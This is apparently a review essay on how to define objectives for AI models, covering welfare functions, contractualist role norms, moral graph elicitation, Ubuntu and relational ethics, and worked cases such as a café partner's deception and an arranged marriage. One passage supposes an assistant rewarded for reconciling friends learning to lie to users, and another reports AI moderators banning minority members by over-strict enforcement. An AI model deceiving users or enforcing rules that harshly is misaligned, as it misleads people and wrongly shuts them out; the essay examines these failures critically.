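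Rosenfeld and Xu argue that ordinary machine learning already contains a welfare function that nobody deliberately chose. A developer who maximises accuracy treats a correct prediction as the benefit and assumes that it is worth the same to everyone. Suppose a school predicts what help each of 100 students needs. A correct prediction is worth 1 unit of benefit to each of 80 students and 5 units to each of the other 20, who would not graduate without the right help. One model is right about all 80 but only 10 of the 20, so it is 90% accurate and produces 80 + 50 = 130 units. Another is right about 65 of the 80 and all of the 20, so it is 85% accurate but produces 65 + 100 = 165 units.

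The framework can also include constraints, such as a fixed number of places on a course. It requires the designer to consider how people will respond, since students who know that places are given according to need may exaggerate theirs. For platforms that pursue revenue, Rosenfeld and Xu want learning methods that let a planner choose how to balance the platform's goal against the public's.

This removes the one-user claim, because everyone in the population counts. The framework keeps the other two individualist claims, since it describes how to allocate resources among self-interested people and builds welfare entirely from their separate benefits. A planner who wanted to protect trust between residents for its own sake would have to add a term for it, or a constraint like the forum's minimum score of 50.

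Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge the familiar objections that the weights are subjective, that comparing benefits between people is difficult, and that the approach needs a central planner. They don't settle who the planner should be. In the cases above, whoever controlled the ranking took that role. Facebook's executives decided that a comment was more meaningful than a like, and X's engineers decided that one axis of disagreement was enough. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a panel of academic judges and the research team selected the feeds.

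Deciding which posts earn points is a political choice, even when the rules treat both parties alike. A post arguing that a party should never compromise on voting rights could earn a point for opposing cooperation between parties. It would need three more points before the feed demoted it, but many campaigners would dispute that it deserved the first. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 argument that moderation by consensus pushes raters in a minority towards the majority's view. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is a reasonable aim, but somebody still has to decide which conflicts are constructive.

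Letting users choose would avoid imposing one goal on everybody. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people rerank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But such a tool may do little for trust in a community, because the people who most enjoy hostile posts are probably the least likely to lower their ranking, and those posts are often about someone other than the reader. If Ben removes jokes about himself from his own feed, Ana can still see them in hers.

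A panel of residents chosen by lottery, like the one that discussed scam advertisements in Taiwan, could instead set the weight on trust for the town's forum. The panel would give the goal more legitimacy than a company's engineers could. But someone would first have to decide whom to include in the lottery, and limiting it to registered users would leave out residents who never joined the forum but are discussed on it.

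## Objectives based on shared norms, roles and relationships

As an alternative to preference matching, Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards for its social role, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. Everyone with a stake in the system should help to negotiate those standards. This view is contractualist, meaning that it derives rules from what people could agree to. Tan and colleagues argue that people can settle norms for a particular kind of system far more easily than they can settle one scale for ranking every outcome. For example, a panel of residents might never agree on how many points of satisfaction a point of trust is worth, yet agree within minutes that their forum shouldn't publish anyone's home address.

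For a general-purpose assistant, they sketch an ideal and leave the details to society. The ideal assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It puts the user's lasting values ahead of a passing request. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone and refuse to do direct harm. It works mainly for its user, but within limits that protect everyone else.

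### Deceiving a business partner

Suppose Maya and Tom own equal shares of a café. A chain has offered Maya $400,000 for the whole business, and Tom doesn't know. Maya asks an assistant to tell him that nobody is interested in the café and to offer him $120,000 for his half. If he accepts, she ends up with $280,000 instead of $200,000, and he ends up $80,000 worse off.

An assistant that only matches Maya's preferences writes the most convincing lie it can. Giving Tom's money equal weight would not prevent this, because the lie leaves the total unchanged, as does queue-jumping by Harriet's robot.

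Tan and colleagues don't set out a procedure for such cases, but their account suggests one:

1. The assistant identifies the roles. It works for Maya, so it can take her side in a negotiation. But Maya is Tom's partner, and partners ordinarily expect to hear about an offer for their business.
2. It looks for a rule that both could accept. Tom has a strong reason to reject a rule that lets assistants help one partner deceive the other. Maya would have the same reason if the chain had called him first. A rule against it costs her only what she would gain by deceiving him.
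3. It finds out what Maya cares about beyond the request. She may feel that she has done most of the work.
4. It declines to write the false sentence. It offers instead to draft a message that tells Tom about the chain's offer and argues that her extra hours entitle her to 60% of the price, or $240,000.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, similarly distinguish persuasion from falsehood, so an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not fabricate a testimonial. The case is harder if Maya tells no lie but leaves out the chain's offer. A stranger buying a painting at a market stall can usually keep quiet about what it is worth, whereas a business partner often has a duty to speak. A ban on false statements would not cover this difference, so the assistant needs to know what partners owe each other as well as what assistants owe their users.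 It also needs Maya to tell it about the offer.

Engineers could train for such a standard with existing methods. Hired raters already judge answers against standards such as truthfulness, and engineers could ask them which reply better fits the role of a good assistant. Many current assistants would probably refuse to write Maya's false sentence. The newer part of the proposal concerns who sets the standard. Nobody will consult Tom about this conversation. Tan and colleagues accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which avoids most of the work of real negotiation. But someone then has to guess what Tom would accept, and a company that earns its money from users like Maya has a reason to guess in her favour.

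People can also genuinely agree to something bad. Kazeev and Phan object that a contractualist process may endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. Maya and Tom, for example, might agree to hide their cash sales from the tax office. Kazeev and Phan would therefore have the system maximise competence, subject to constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no agreement can weaken.

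The honesty constraint also rules out kind lies. If developers rewarded an assistant for reconciling friends, it might learn to tell Ana that Ben misses her, whether or not he does. Kazeev and Phan want to grade advice by results such as repaired relationships instead of by users' approval, but the user's goal determines which result counts. If Ana only wants to win the argument, an assistant gets no reward for repairing the friendship. The floor protects Ben from some wrongs, but the rest of the objective depends on what Ana wants.

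### Recording why people choose

A record of what people chose is an incomplete basis for a role's standards because it leaves out their reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts a career ahead of relationships produces the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. More information is lost as it moves up through organisations. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a set of engagement metrics for the recommender, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. They use "full-stack alignment" to mean designing AI systems and the institutions around them together, so that information about what people value is not lost at these steps.

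They also criticise principles written as plain text. Suppose a student asks an assistant that has been instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts could each count as helpful. Plain text also allows political slogans, which may express loyalty to a side more than a considered view.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value or norm without dictating which ones people should hold. A model might include only criteria that people regard as part of living well, or only norms that some community practises. It might require that a value be useful from many standpoints, or that people be able to justify a norm to one another. It might also require a new value to improve on an older one. For example, respect for the listener can explain when honesty should give way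 to tact.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the best-developed example, Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about how an assistant should answer a particular request. If someone offers a slogan, the model asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then filters out merely practical criteria and records those that reflect something the person cherishes on a "values card". For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the card would include whether the place is intimate enough but leave out whether it is open.

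Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge whether following one would be wiser than following the other in that situation. These judgments link the cards into a "moral graph". For the quarrel with Ben, the different formats might record the following:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference ordering | Ana ranks the apology above validation |
| Plain-text principle | "Be a good friend" |
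| Values card | When a friend is hurt, look for what he was counting on and for chances to make it up to him |
| Moral graph | In a quarrel with an old friend, participants judge that card wiser than one about standing one's ground |

The graph can produce a different ranking from a vote. For example, if 60 of 100 participants hold the card about standing one's ground and 10 hold the card about what the friend was counting on, the first card would win a vote. But the graph can rank the second higher if 45 of the 60 judge it wiser once they see it.

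Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values held by women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

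Encouragingly, people who disagree about abortion could accept the procedure, but the test measured only participants' opinions of the process and its output. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for later work, so the test can't show whether such a model would give better advice or whether its users would keep more of their friends. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as still mostly theoretical.

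The interviewer is another weak point. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue with an AI, it is hard to distinguish people's own values from those the model suggested and they accepted. The same could happen in these interviews, and a model that favours growth over connection when it gives advice might do the same when it helps people write their cards. Klingefjord and colleagues also say that their approach is poorly suited to situations where one side's gain in power is the other's loss, and Maya's plan for Tom is close to such a situation.

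Values cards don't assume that people are self-interested, since they let a system record that Ana cares about a friendship for its own sake. But each card still describes what one person attends to. For group norms, Edelman and colleagues point to programs that observe many people and infer a norm when individual desires can't explain what they all do. If everyone in an office keeps one meeting room free for emergencies, although each would gain by booking it, the program infers a rule and follows it. Such a program could learn an unjust custom just as easily, so Edelman and colleagues want systems to consider whether people can justify a norm to those it affects. They give the example of AI moderators that fail this test by enforcing a rule so strictly that they ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

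### Relational ethics and Ubuntu

In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) argues that people become who they are through relationships, so a system that treats them as self-contained individuals with fixed traits misdescribes them. She contrasts this relational view with a tradition running from Descartes that values detached and universal knowledge. Her sources include Black feminist thought, research that treats thinking as embodied interaction with the world, and Ubuntu.

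She is mainly concerned with systems that sort people, for example to allocate medical care, welfare benefits or jobs. She wants designers to begin with the communities that such systems harm most, to treat their lived experience as knowledge, and to examine the history and power relations behind a dataset before adjusting the model. For Ana's assistant, this would mean asking people in Ben's position, whom users discuss but developers rarely consult, how the advice has affected them.

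Birhane deliberately offers critical reflection rather than "solutions", so she proposes no objective. She thinks turning social questions into mathematics gives them a "veneer of objectivity". An engineer can't derive a reward from her account, and she might well see the attempt as part of the problem. Her approach can still change whose complaints a company investigates, or lead it to abandon a project. It helps less when two vulnerable people want incompatible things from the same system.

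Ubuntu is a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa in which a person becomes a person through other people. Birhane quotes the philosopher John Mbiti's version: "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am." In *Human-centric AI*, Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy (2023) conclude that the fates of a community's members are linked and that developers should involve them in decisions. They discuss a health algorithm that used the cost of people's care to estimate how ill they were. Black Americans had less access to care and so spent less on it, which made them look healthier than they were. Taylor and colleagues think people who study unequal health care could have warned the developers.

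They pair Ubuntu with "maximum feasible participation", a requirement in a 1964 American anti-poverty law that poor residents help to run the programmes meant for them. The phrase caused years of argument until a 1967 amendment reserved at least a third of the seats on each programme's board for representatives of the poor. An auditor can check such a quota, but it determines who takes part in decisions, and engineers would still have to work out how to score a reply.

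Ubuntu also raises a difficulty for any formula that computes the value of a situation from separate scores, such as W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), because the formula takes each person's score as given. If Ana's friendship with Ben helped to form what she cares about, ending it may change the standard by which she judges her life. A year later, she might rate her life at 7 because she no longer misses the kind of loyalty they had, while by her earlier standard it might be a 4. Ubuntu makes this problem easier to see but doesn't determine which score a developer should use.

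### Can training capture what people owe each other?

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue that preference training cannot capture relational ethics because "relational obligations are not preferences". In their view, a preference is what someone would choose if asked, whereas a system's design can create an obligation without anyone choosing it. They mean the obligations that arise when companies build chatbots that people grow attached to, not Ana's obligations to Ben.

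Pasandi and Pasandi use the companion app Replika as one of their cases. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, its maker removed romantic and sexual features without warning. Users described something like bereavement, and the share of posts about mental health on their Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Pasandi and Pasandi would require a company to give users notice and support before it changes a companion's personality.

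Obligations differ from preferences, since Ana may owe Ben an apology whatever she prefers. But comparisons between answers can teach a system about obligations. Truthfulness isn't a preference either, yet raters can judge which of two answers is more truthful. They can also judge which of two replies shows more respect for a promise. A reward model can learn from these judgments, though it can also pick up the raters' blind spots. Comparisons are less useful for duties that fall on the company. For example, training Replika's model differently would not have given its users any notice.

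Pasandi and Pasandi have a better argument that preference training can miss attachment, because it usually compares single replies and attachment develops over months. It can miss broken promises for the same reason. Suppose that on Monday an assistant helps Ana write a message promising to help Ben move house on Saturday, and on Friday she asks it for a polite excuse not to go. A rater who sees only Friday's exchange may give the excuse the highest rating.

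Trajectory-level feedback would have raters compare whole histories, and engineers would fit the Bradley-Terry formula to those comparisons. Early preference training for simulated robots was similar, in that people compared short clips of movement. But a longer record is not enough. If a history's score is just the sum of scores for each message considered alone, Friday's excuse would still get full marks. The score also has to depend on what came before. Tan and colleagues mention "reward machines", which make the reward depend on a record of what has already happened. Here the record could show whether Ana's promise is outstanding, kept, broken or released. An excuse might lower the score by 5 points while the promise is outstanding, but not once Ben has released her from it.

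Collecting such feedback would take a lot of time. A year of weekly ten-minute conversations takes almost nine hours to read, so comparing two such histories would take a rater more than two working days. Raters would also see a great deal of people's private lives. Another language model could read the conversations instead, but the assumptions about relationships built into that model would then affect the scores.

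A written principle requires far fewer resources. It could tell the assistant to remind users of promises they seem to have forgotten and to suggest asking for a release before offering an excuse. Pasandi and Pasandi classify training on principles as limited to single outputs, yet a principle can refer to earlier conversations if the assistant remembers them. Written principles do have the problem that Edelman and colleagues raise about plain text. If Ana wants to cancel because she is exhausted, a principle about promises conflicts with one about her well-being, and the wording does not settle the conflict.

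Both methods could therefore capture much of what people owe each other, although Pasandi and Pasandi deny this. But neither gives Ben the standing that a promise gives him to demand that Ana keep her word or to let her off. An assistant that penalises excuses on his behalf can only guess which he would do. For his decision to count, he needs some way to communicate it.

### When the community is wrong

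The more an objective rewards norms and relationships, the more it can hurt someone who needs to break them. For example, a 22-year-old woman might ask an assistant how to refuse a marriage her family has arranged. The audit of advice in ten countries would score support for her as individualist. If the marriage gives each of eight relatives 1 point and takes 6 from her, the family gains 2 points in total, so an objective that sums their welfare favours the marriage. Extra points for keeping the family together would strengthen the case against her, and a program that learned norms by watching the family might infer that daughters accept arranged marriages.

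Liberals answer that whether she marries is for her to decide, and that eight relatives have no more right to decide it than one. The objection also applies to how designers find out what a community wants. Parents and elders often speak for a family, so a developer who consults the family may hear agreement from everyone except the person who has to go through with the wedding. A theory that relationships make people who they are could even let others dismiss her refusal as a failure to understand herself. If the family is violent, an assistant rewarded for reconciling families could send her back to people who will hurt her.

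A system that matches a user's preferences at least takes her refusals into account. But Tan and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to oppressive surroundings, and that social norms can lead people to want things that are against their own interests. A daughter raised to obey may ask for help in obeying, and a preference-matching assistant will help her. Liberals therefore also need a standard beyond what the user asks for.

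One reply from defenders of relational views is relational autonomy, the idea that people develop and keep the ability to run their own lives with other people's support. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) hold that preferences arise through relationships, and that this explains how individuality is possible. On such a view, some relationships support a person's judgment and others destroy it, so autonomy itself can be a reason to leave a relationship. An assistant following this view would ask the woman who she can talk to freely and whether an aunt or a former teacher might take her side.

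This reply concedes most of what the liberal asked for, because it judges a family by how it affects one member's ability to decide. It is also hard to apply to a woman who has friends and her own income, thinks the match over and accepts it. A theorist who insists that no autonomous woman would accept overrules her, much as controlling parents would, but one who takes her acceptance at face value may be respecting a choice that years of pressure produced.

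A simpler protection is a right of exit, under which communities may live by norms that outsiders dislike, provided that members can leave. The assistant would then help the woman find money, documents and somewhere safe to stay before she tells her family. Relying on this right means accepting that each person has the final say over whether to belong, and it does little for those who stay. The right may also be of little use to someone who would lose her home and contact with her siblings at once.

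Exit also affects design. If the whole family shares one assistant that treats them all as principals, her parents could find out that she is looking for a room. To protect her, the assistant has to be able to serve her alone and in confidence, even if everyone else in the household objects and her father pays for the account. This requires the one-user arrangement that critics of individualism often want to relax.

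A third reply is Tan and colleagues' contractualism, which requires that developers be able to justify a system's standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. One way to apply this is to compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. The woman's complaint against a norm of obedience is 6, and no relative's complaint against letting her refuse is more than 1, so the norm fails however many relatives there are. For serious disagreements about harm, Tan and colleagues mention a similar rule that gives all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

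Anyone who gives this reply concedes that a community has no claims beyond those its members can put to one another. Her father can still argue that the family's traditions matter for their own sake, but he has to offer this as a reason she could accept. Much also depends on the word "reasonably". If he says that her refusal would shame him for life and puts his loss at 10, his complaint becomes the largest. Somebody has to decide that it doesn't count, and the obvious ground is that a daughter's marriage is not her father's to arrange without her consent. This is the liberal's premise, and the procedure depended on it from the start. Kazeev and Phan would write such premises into a fixed floor. But their floor includes lawfulness, which doesn't protect her where the law favours her father, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

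Leaving doesn't end all her obligations to her family. She may have a younger brother at home who relies on her and whom she has promised not to abandon. A good assistant would help her rent the room and then work out how she can keep seeing him without her parents learning where she lives. An assistant would overlook him if it treated the whole family as a danger, while one that valued only family unity would use him as a reason for her to stay.
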